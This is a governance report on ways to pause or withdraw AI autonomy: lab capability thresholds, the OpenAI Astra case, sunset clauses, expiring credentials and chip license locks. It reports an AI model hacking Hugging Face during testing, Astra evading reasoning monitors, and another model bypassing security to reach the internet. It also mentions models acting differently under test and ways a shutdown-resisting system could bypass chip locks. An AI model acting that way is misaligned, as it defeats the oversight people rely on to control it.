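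Their defense depends on the belief that stopping alone would do a company too much harm, which later events made less convincing. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They did it anyway, so a single company can evidently pause for a short time, though no leading company has tried a long pause.

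Anthropic's delay was also an ad hoc decision. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted it, and the policy no longer required it. A company can pause without a trigger fixed in advance, but then outsiders can't predict when it will pause or object when it doesn't.

### What the companies promise now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 keeps February's structure of industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The February version retained some promises that apply whatever rivals do, such as maintaining Anthropic's existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. But it described the roadmap's goals as "no hard commitments". Anthropic revised the policy three times between the February rewrite and the end of May, and one revision changed a threshold.

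OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter as written. It sets High and Critical thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In May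 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company also decided case by case which safeguards a dangerous model needed, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. A rule that allows further testing instead of a pause is a weak tripwire, because a company under pressure can nearly always choose the tests.

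The companies' frameworks helped to shape new laws, including California's, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These fines could supply the missing penalty, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and a promise to halt development is probably one of them. Even if the law covers that promise, a company can change its own framework.

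### Astra crosses the threshold

OpenAI's most serious tripwire was triggered for the first time in August 2026, when the company was testing Astra, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model meets the definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

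OpenAI was already tightening security when the Astra results arrived. Shortly before, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold |
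| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | Formally judged Astra to be Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI later said it paused after the Hugging Face breach to secure its training systems, so the pause might well have happened without any threshold. The threshold's effects are easier to see in the extra restrictions on Astra and its delayed release.

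Work on Astra never stopped completely. Training and tests that met the new rules continued, and engineers moved the other jobs to more secure systems one at a time, starting with safety research. By August 18, a significant number had still not been moved.

OpenAI added safeguards at each stage. It isolated programs that run code written by a model, limited their access to the internet and encrypted its stored copies of Astra. It extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. New versions also had to pass a behavioral test before employees could use them as coding agents, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

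For customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

One of these safeguards, the monitors, was weaker than it looked. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this written reasoning better than Sol did, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was less likely than Sol to break the rules.

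### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The framework called for a halt to development, but OpenAI halted only part of it. The company restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's defenders can answer that the halt was only supposed to last until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and that it did so within weeks. But OpenAI wrote those requirements while the model was on hold, and then judged for itself that it had met them.

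The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The gap between the High and Critical levels gave OpenAI too little time to prepare. After rating Sol as High, it found within a few days of testing that its next major model might be Critical, before it had agreed what a Critical model required.

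Still, OpenAI did declare the threshold crossed, even though the evidence was mixed. Astra scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting software flaws, but some of those flaws had probably appeared in its training data. When OpenAI tested it on 20 newer ones, it did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. The company's experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer. However, the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 problems and Sol only 34. A company that wanted to keep the rating at High could have used Irregular's result to argue for it.

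The people who made the decision all worked for or governed OpenAI. An internal group of senior staff advises whether a model has crossed a threshold and what safeguards it needs, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders cannot easily tell how independent the staff are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists.

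Karnofsky's theory of incentives predicts that a company in this position would keep quiet. OpenAI may have acted differently because the Hugging Face breach had just made the danger hard to deny, and because it could decide for itself how much work to stop. Declaring the threshold crossed therefore meant a pause of a few weeks rather than an open-ended halt. Calling a model Critical also publicizes its capabilities.

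The review *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts the Critical rating but doubts that the pauses achieved much. OpenAI said in September that it had been training a stronger internal model since August 28, the day it restarted the large run. By September 5 it had used that model to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. If a week of training can produce such an advance, a halt of three or four weeks delays the danger only slightly. The main value of a halt is that engineers can use the time to build safeguards that remain useful afterward.

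Within weeks, OpenAI had to stop again. In September, it paused training and testing for most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. This incident, rather than a capability threshold, prompted the pause. The threshold had led OpenAI to improve its security, but not enough to contain its next models.

### Stock exchanges, budget deficits and landing approaches

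Other fields have used triggers fixed in advance for much longer. American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time circuit breakers stopped trading without anyone having to decide whether the fall was serious enough. A review by the exchanges and other firms concluded that the breakers had worked as intended. They gave traders time to find out what was happening, although prices kept falling until March 23.

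The European Union's deficit rule used a measure that was almost as clear. Governments were supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national income, and euro members that persistently broke the rule could face fines of up to 0.5% of national income. Germany had pressed for strict enforcement in the 1990s. By 2003, Germany and France were over the limit for the second year, and the European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to penalties.

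The finance ministers of the euro countries made the decision. Neither France nor Germany could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. On November 25, the Commission got too little support from the ministers, who put the procedure on hold. The EU's highest court annulled that suspension the next year, but it could not make the ministers impose penalties. In 2005, governments loosened the rule. As supporters of tripwires recommend, Germany had agreed on a response before it knew which country the response would hurt, but it abandoned the response when it would have hurt Germany.

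An automatic trigger can fail too. China introduced its own stock-market breaker on January 4, 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market on its first day and again on January 7, within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended it that evening. The two limits were so close together that the first halt seems to have encouraged people to sell before the second.

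| Trigger | Measure | Who judged | Length of halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock breaker, 2020 | Exact | Automatic | 15 minutes | Fired all four times |
| Chinese stock breaker, 2016 | Exact | Automatic | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Fired, then suspended after four days |
| EU deficit rule, 2003 | Fairly exact | Other governments | Years of budget cuts | Ministers put it on hold |
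| Unstable landing approach | Fairly exact | The pilots | Minutes | Pilots obey about 3% of the time |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Vague | Anthropic | No fixed end | Replaced before use |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Vague | OpenAI | Weeks | Partly obeyed |

A clear measure is evidently not enough, since the deficit rule and the landing rule both had one and neither was reliably followed. A short halt helps because it is easier to accept, and the two triggers that demanded the longest sacrifice were set aside. But pilots hardly ever abandon a landing when the rule requires it, even though doing so usually takes only minutes. Who or what applies the trigger seems to matter more. Both automatic breakers fired every time the market reached the limit, while people with a stake in the outcome usually found a reason to continue. OpenAI is the partial exception, and one of its models had just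 broken into another company's systems.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly as the cases differ in other ways. Whether a trigger stops every competitor is probably as important as the judge. The American breaker stops all traders at once, so nobody loses business to a rival who carries on. A pledge by one AI company stops only that company, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge. This difference favors industry-wide rules. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for common safety standards so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out to faster ones.

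Capability thresholds probably can't become fully automatic, because no single number measures whether a model could cause a catastrophe the way a price index measures a market crash. It is more realistic to have qualified outside auditors judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they would need access to the models and the authority to make findings that bind the company.

Developers could copy the short, fixed halt more easily. In November, Anthropic announced a version of this, which it calls experimental. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. The wait applies whether or not anyone finds a problem, so staff don't need to argue over whether a result is dangerous. They could still argue about what counts as an advance.

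### A tripwire for a running service

Triggers for withdrawing autonomy can use more exact measures than capability thresholds can, because a running system produces results that people can count. Suppose the invented company with 10,000 customer queries a day checks a random sample of 200 of its AI system's answers every evening. If more than 10 are wrong, the system automatically loses permission to answer alone from the next morning.

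If the AI's true error rate is 2%, the sample will contain more than 10 errors by chance on about one day in 400, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate rises to 6%, the tripwire will fire on about two days in three, with an 88% chance of firing within two days. A larger sample would detect the increase sooner but take more staff time.

The action a trigger requires must not give staff more work than they can handle. The company's staff can answer only 3,000 queries a day, so managers would probably disable a trigger that sent every query to staff. A better rule might send staff the 3,000 most serious queries and hold the rest, or let the AI keep answering simple questions such as opening hours. Utah could write a similar rule for prescription renewals, requiring its AI office to restore full physician review if the software missed its safety benchmarks.

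The rule also needs a condition for ending the halt. The company could restore the AI's permission after someone has found the cause and 200 new answers contain no more than 4 errors. Without one, managers would face the same commercial pressure over when to restart as they would have faced over whether to stop.

Somebody other than the team that runs the AI should be able to change the limit, and the team itself should not. Any change should take effect only after a delay, perhaps a month. Otherwise the team could raise the limit from 10 errors to 15 just before reaching it. The sample should come from ordinary customers' queries, because some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test.

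## The case for authority that expires unless renewed

A tripwire, such as a capability threshold, stops an AI system only after someone has measured a problem and acknowledged it. A sunset clause ends the system's authority to act on its own by a set date unless the people who want it to continue win a new decision, so no one has to find a problem first. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws of this kind make up a significant part of the business of the US Congress.

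In theory, a legislature can repeal a permanent law whenever it likes. In practice, legislators rarely return to a law that causes no scandal, and anyone with a veto can block a repeal. Suppose that two chambers and a president must all agree to repeal a permission for an AI system, and that each has a 40% chance of wanting to end it, independently of the others. The chance of repeal is

0.4³ = 6.4%

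If the permission instead expires unless all three renew it, one refusal is enough, and the chance that it ends is

1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

The permission is now about twelve times as likely to end, even though nobody has changed their mind. Real politicians bargain, so the difference would be smaller in practice. The arithmetic is also awkward for supporters of sunset clauses, because a permission that each of the three probably favors would still end more often than not. Where a single office makes the decision, as in Utah, the chance of the permission ending is 40% with or without the clause, so the clause does little more than force the office to decide by a certain date.

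The legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker want agencies' powers to lapse at regular intervals so that Congress has a reason to update old laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*. Antonios Kouroutakis, in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), defends sunset clauses as a way to make governments ask parliament again for powers they received in an emergency. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try out a rule on a limited scale and then evaluate it. Utah's AI pilots combine a sunset clause with this kind of experiment.

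The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar is the best-known skeptic of expiry dates. In *Lasting legislation* (2011), she argues that they do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they make the political process worse.

### Surveillance, guns, taxes and Texas agencies

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress extended both provisions six more times between 2009 and 2019, along with a later power to watch foreign suspects who had no known link to a terrorist group.

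One of those deadlines, in 2015, led to a reform. The powers lapsed for about a day, and Congress restored them only in a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The three powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020, while the House and Senate were still arguing over changes. A compromise failed that May after President Trump threatened to veto it. After this lapse, investigators could still use the powers in cases opened before it.

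Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a warrant, was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Congress instead extended the law by ten days and then by 45, and it lapsed on June 12.

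House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on this power. But the collection didn't stop when the power lapsed. A special court approves the program for a year at a time, and the law lets an approved program run until that approval ends, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The court last approved it on March 17, so the program can continue until March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

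Some lawmakers doubted that this would hold up in court, though the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants tighter privacy rules, pointed to a 2008 ruling that supports it. By July, Congress had moved on to other business, which Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) attributed partly to the continuing collection. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The law was still lapsed in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

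The federal ban on assault weapons also expired, in September 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. It prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep those they already owned. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52–47 to add an extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill 90–8. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, had found that renewing it would probably have little effect on gun violence, so its supporters had weak evidence to offer.

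By contrast, Congress made most of its temporary 2017 tax cuts permanent. It had set most of the cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025, largely because Senate budget rules made it hard to pass permanent ones with a simple majority. The July 2025 vote to make them permanent was 51–50 in the Senate and 218–214 in the House. Supporters of sunset clauses had argued that each expiry would make Congress face the full cost of continuing. This case supports Kysar instead, because Senate Republicans measured the cost against the tax rates already in force, which made keeping those rates look almost free.

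Texas has the longest record of reviewing whole agencies. Since 1977, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has examined most state agencies about once every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. In more than 500 reviews, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 others. Most of the rest survived with changes, which supporters reasonably count as a success, since an agency that might close has to take criticism seriously. But fewer than one in ten reviews led to an agency being abolished.

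### Why some authorities lapse

| Authority | What would follow a lapse | Who wanted renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act's last three powers, 2020 | Investigators use other powers and keep them for open cases | Intelligence agencies | Lapsed |
| Section 702, 2026 | Collection continues until March 2027 | Intelligence agencies | Lapsed on paper |
| Assault-weapons ban, 2004 | Shops sell the guns again | Gun-control groups, against a strong gun lobby | Lapsed |
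| 2017 tax cuts, 2025 | Taxes rise for most households | Taxpayers and businesses | Mostly permanent |
| Texas Medical Board, 2017 | Nobody licenses the state's doctors | Doctors and hospitals | Renewed |
| Texas Residential Construction Commission, 2009 | Home buyers take disputes to court | Home builders | Abolished |

The lapses differ from the renewals mainly in how much people depended on the authority and what alternative they had. Wherever an authority lapsed, people could get by without it or go on much as before, whereas losing one that survived would have quickly hurt large numbers of people. Organized support doesn't distinguish them very well, since intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers in both 2020 and 2026, and the Texas building industry had backed its commission.

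This fits the theory in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on whether a few key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one ended, not on the temporary policy itself. Two of the Patriot Act powers show how acceptable a lapse can be. By 2020, the government had never used the power over suspects without a known terrorist link, and it had already shut down the phone-records program that replaced bulk collection. That program had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

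The six cases are a small, hand-picked sample, and accidents played a large part in them. Section 702 seemed close to renewal in early June, until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting intelligence chief and Democrats withdrew their support. Nobody had concluded that the country could do without the surveillance. An AI system's permission, or a rule that restrains such a system, could lapse for equally irrelevant reasons.

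A sunset clause can therefore fail in two opposite ways. If a lapse would be intolerable, people will renew the authority regardless of the evidence. If nothing changes after a lapse, as with Section 702, the deadline puts no pressure on anyone. The clause puts the most pressure on people when a lapse would be inconvenient but tolerable, and for a service run by AI, whether it would be depends mainly on the manual fallback.

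### Writing the clause for a service run by AI

The same test suggests that the expiry date in the contract for Utah's prescription pilot would be least likely to end the AI's autonomy when the AI had the most. While physicians approve every prescription renewal, the state could let Doctronic's permission lapse with little disruption. Once physicians check only random samples and have filled their free hours with other patients, a lapse would leave people waiting for their medicine. Patients, physicians and the company would then all want the permission renewed, and the easiest alternative would be another company's AI.

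The 2024 law that created Utah's AI office was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027.

A better clause could improve the odds, starting with the length of the term. A short term limits how much people come to depend on the system, but it may end before anyone knows whether the system is safe. Utah requires physicians to review 250 renewals before a group of drugs moves to lighter review. If they found no serious errors in those renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checked renewals without a serious error. If the software handled 2,000 renewals a month and physicians checked 5% of them, collecting that evidence would take 30 months, longer than the 12-month agreement.

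The state could solve this by checking more renewals in the months before the decision. Otherwise it will gather evidence more slowly as it becomes more dependent, and it will have to renew on trust. The agreement should also specify what the evidence must show, including how well the service copes in a withdrawal drill, since officials need to know how much disruption a lapse would cause. Quandt reaches a similar view in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, using data on American states. In his account, sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and they become "symbolic deadlines" without a thorough review.

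Who decides on renewal matters at least as much. Utah's AI office grants the permission, monitors the pilot and would decide whether to continue it. Requiring the medical licensing board to also approve renewal would restore some of the advantage calculated earlier. If each body independently has a 40% chance of wanting to stop, the chance that the permission ends rises from 40% to 64%. Doctronic could fairly object that most of the board has already asked the state to suspend the pilot, and that doctors have a financial interest in work that software might take from them. An independent panel with a few medical members might be fairer.

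The renewal decision also needs its own vote. In 2017, leaders of the Texas Senate held up the bill that would have renewed the Medical Board, to force a special session on other subjects, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. In June 2026, Trump said he would not approve Section 702 without an unrelated election law. Bundling can also save a permission that might fail alone. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress in November to keep Section 702 out of the annual defense bill and other must-pass laws, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A state that put its AI permissions in a health budget would have the same problem, because legislators would be unlikely to reject hospital funding in order to stop an AI system.

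The clause must also cover systems that are already running on the expiry date. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind up its business. Vietnam's new AI law gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, according to Perez, though the authorities can suspend a dangerous one sooner. These periods prevent a sudden stop, but officials can exploit them. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that the US government has in the past sought new surveillance orders shortly before the law expired, so that the orders would outlast it. An AI office could similarly sign a new agreement the week before its authority ended.

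A gentler default for a prescribing system would be to return to the previous stage when its permission expires. If nobody renewed the permission for random checks, physicians would go back to reviewing prescription renewals soon after the software issued them, and later to approving each one before it was issued. Patients would still get their drugs, so officials could tolerate letting the permission lapse. This works only if the state keeps enough physicians available for the heavier review.

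When an AI system's authority expires, the safeguards attached to it should remain in force. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, made this point about surveillance in *Letting FISA Section 702 Lapse Is a Gamble* (Grassley, 2026), warning that the program's rules on privacy, transparency and accountability would lapse along with the surveillance authority. For AI systems, duties to keep records, report incidents and preserve evidence should be permanent.

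Even a well-designed lapse may not return people to where they started. Temporary laws can keep influencing behavior after they expire, including behavior that never depended on enforcement, according to the law article *After the sunset*. Patients who have had a year of instant refills may not go back to waiting for an appointment, and some might turn to an unlicensed service instead.

### Stop orders that expire

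Perez applies expiry to the opposite problem, a government that stops an AI system and never lets it restart. Under this proposal, the agency overseeing a system could order cloud companies and other hosts to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to state its reasons, set the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary.

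When an order restricting an AI system expires unless renewed, inaction favors the system. Officials can use emergency powers on thin evidence, and a company that is losing money every day needs protection from an order with no end. A short limit might also make officials more willing to act, since a mistaken order would do less damage. If June's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had expired after two weeks, the government would have had to justify keeping the controls for their last few days.

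An agency with too few staff could miss the renewal date while the system is still unsafe. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, avoids this by setting no time limit. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. That seems the safer default where a restart could be catastrophic. For lesser harms, Perez's expiry is fairer, as long as a system can restart only after someone has certified that it meets the conditions.

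### Credentials and chips

An expiry date in a law or contract doesn't switch off the AI system it covers. If Doctronic's agreement expired, its software would still work, and someone would have to notice that it was still in use, object and, if necessary, go to court.

Governments sometimes decline to enforce their own deadlines. In 2024, Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day. Trump then told officials not to enforce the law, and he repeatedly extended that order until a sale went through a year later. About 170 million Americans used the app, which helps explain why he found the deadline so easy to ignore.

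When an AI agent's authority has a technical expiry, nobody has to act to end it. The agent proves that it may open a database or send a payment by presenting a credential, usually a short piece of data that the receiving system checks. Many credentials last an hour or less. Once one expires, the receiving system refuses the agent's next request, even if nobody is watching or the agent objects.

Engineers often trust expiry more than cancellation. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, but browsers don't reliably check whether someone has cancelled one. Partly for that reason, browser makers and certificate companies agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in steps, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

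The weak point is renewal. Most organizations let a program renew credentials automatically, since nobody wants to approve one every hour. Each credential then expires on schedule, but no person decides whether to renew it, so the agent keeps its authority by default. One remedy is to add a longer permission that a named person must renew every month or quarter. The program could renew the hourly credential only while that permission is in force.

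Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a way to join legal and technical expiry. Organizations would register each AI agent with a legally responsible person and attach a machine-readable legal instrument, which software would check each time the agent acts. An expired permission would presumably fail that check, so the legal expiry date would take effect without a court. The proposal covers only agents that organizations register and systems that require the check. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among the work still to do.

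Other proposals, two of which Perez describes, would build the expiry into the processors that run AI models. In a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested fitting chips with a security module that would let them work only with a periodically renewed license key. In 2025, James Petrie and Aarne described built-in software that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. If nobody renewed the authorization, the chip would stop running AI models.

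A lock in the chip could stop an AI system even if its operator refused to turn it off, whereas a credential controlled by that operator could not. A system that resisted shutdown would also have to bypass the lock, steal the signing key or move to chips without a lock. Perez argues that no agent should be able to decide whether a stop command binds it or to disable the means of enforcing that command, and the same should apply to renewals. But Perez notes that the scheme's value would depend on who decides on renewals and what evidence they see. A regulator that renewed every key automatically would add expense without checking whether the systems should keep running. Chips already in data centers also lack such locks.

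### What an automatic cutoff could do

In December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks, and about 32 million O2 users in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. The outage happened because no one had replaced the certificate in time, not because anyone had decided to cut users off or thought the software was dangerous.

A longer credential gives staff more time to repair a failed renewal, but it gives a misbehaving agent the same extra time. Suppose a credential lasts for a time *T* and a program replaces it at intervals of *r*. Whenever renewal stops, the agent has between

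*T* − *r* and *T*

left, whatever the reason. With a 60-minute credential that a program replaces every 20 minutes, staff have at least 40 minutes to fix a breakdown. But if they refuse renewal because an agent is sending 200 faulty payments an hour, it can send between 133 and 200 more before it stops. With a six-minute credential that the program replaces every two minutes, it could send no more than 20, but a six-minute breakdown would halt every agent. For a chip license that lasts a month, the delay could be weeks, so chip licenses suit slow decisions about who may run AI and are little use in an emergency. Operators still need a way to cancel access at once.

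The formula from the start of this report shows when automatic expiry is worth the risk of accidental cutoffs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system will need to be withdrawn, in which case leaving it in place would cause a loss of 1,000 and withdrawing it a loss of 100. If expiry raises the chance that withdrawal works from 40% to 80%, its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × 900 = 18. If it also creates a 10% chance of an accidental cutoff with a loss of 100, the expected loss from accidents is 10, so expiry is worthwhile. If people depend on the system so much that losing it causes a loss of 600, the benefit falls to 8 and the expected loss from accidents rises to 60, so expiry is no longer worthwhile.

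An automatic cutoff therefore suits a research agent or a coding assistant much better than a system that balances a power grid. For an essential service, the technical expiry should move the system to a safer mode, such as one in which a person approves each action, and only if staff are available to do so. Operators can also stagger the expiry dates so that a mistake doesn't stop everything at once, and set alarms well before each date.

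Some organizations will also want an emergency extension. Congress's extensions of ten days and then 45 days show how easily one extension leads to another. A safer rule would allow a single short extension, approved by someone outside the team that runs the system, with the next expiry date already fixed.

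## The view that the option closes as AI grows more capable

Sunset clauses, drills and exit plans are useful only while people can still insist on withdrawal. Some researchers think AI will take that ability away whatever safeguards people set up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It describes a future in which people hand over work and decisions to AI one step at a time, usually for good reasons, until they have too little influence to take anything back. No AI system has to rebel or even malfunction for this to happen.

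### Why institutions serve people

Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote or shop elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people's work may matter more, though it is less visible. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them educated and willing to cooperate. Soldiers can also refuse orders. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labor.

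When AI does the work, people lose this hold even though no one's formal rights change. In the invented company that receives 10,000 customer queries a day, a walkout by the 200 people who used to answer them would have stopped the service. Once AI handles 9,000 of the queries, the remaining 20 people could stop only a tenth of it. A company that cuts staff who can do the work therefore loses both a fallback and people whose demands managers have to take seriously.

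The best historical evidence for this argument is the "rentier state", whose government relies on oil or similar income instead of taxes and can more easily ignore its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners also have plenty of political influence in most democracies, though they do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both examples come from societies that still depend on human work, so neither shows what would happen if nobody's work were necessary.

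### Competition, dependence and advice

Competition discourages firms from withdrawing autonomy from AI and also rewards them for delegating to it, because a firm whose staff check every decision works more slowly and at higher cost than a rival that lets AI decide. The law adds to this pressure because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but nothing comparable for AI.

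Skills can start to disappear before AI can do a job. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it and employers spend less on teaching it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A single hospital can't protect its manual fallback from this, because it can't offer refresher practice to people who never trained.

Dependence then increases the loss from withdrawing the system. In the first worked example of the option's value, the option is worth keeping only while this loss, *S*, stays below 500. Suppose *S* starts at 100 and grows by half each year as the organization builds more on the system. After four years *S* reaches 506, and a sensible manager would stop paying for drills and spare staff. If the loss from leaving a bad system in place were 10,000 instead, the manager would keep paying for about 11 years. In both cases the option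 eventually disappears without anyone miscalculating.

The people deciding whether to withdraw autonomy also need advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People might need more AI to review the AI's reasoning. If Utah reached that stage, officials in its AI office would read an AI-written summary of the prescription software's errors, then ask another AI system how many patients would miss their medicine if the state withdrew the software. The officials would still have all their legal authority. Even honest advice might favor continuing, because the harms of stopping are immediate and easy to count.

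AI companies already ask AI for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, includes Claude's review of that assessment. People can still judge the evidence without Claude, so its review is a useful second opinion, and the situation is very different from the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another would only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, it would depend less on its citizens while they depended more on it, and the companies could use their profits to influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely the outcome is or how long it would take.

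### Yearly drills and tenfold changes

A slow loss of influence would leave decades to respond, but AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

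2^(*t*/3.6)

A year contains 3.33 doublings, which multiply task length by about 10. Two years contain 6.67, which multiply it by about 100.

| Interval | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new model does AI research | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | Practice sessions for fallback staff | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 3.2 times |
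| 1 year | Yearly withdrawal drill | 10 times |
| 2 years | Two-year sunset clause | 102 times |

The same formula gives a trillionfold increase over the 12 years between Texas's agency reviews, which is a good reason not to extend the trend very far.

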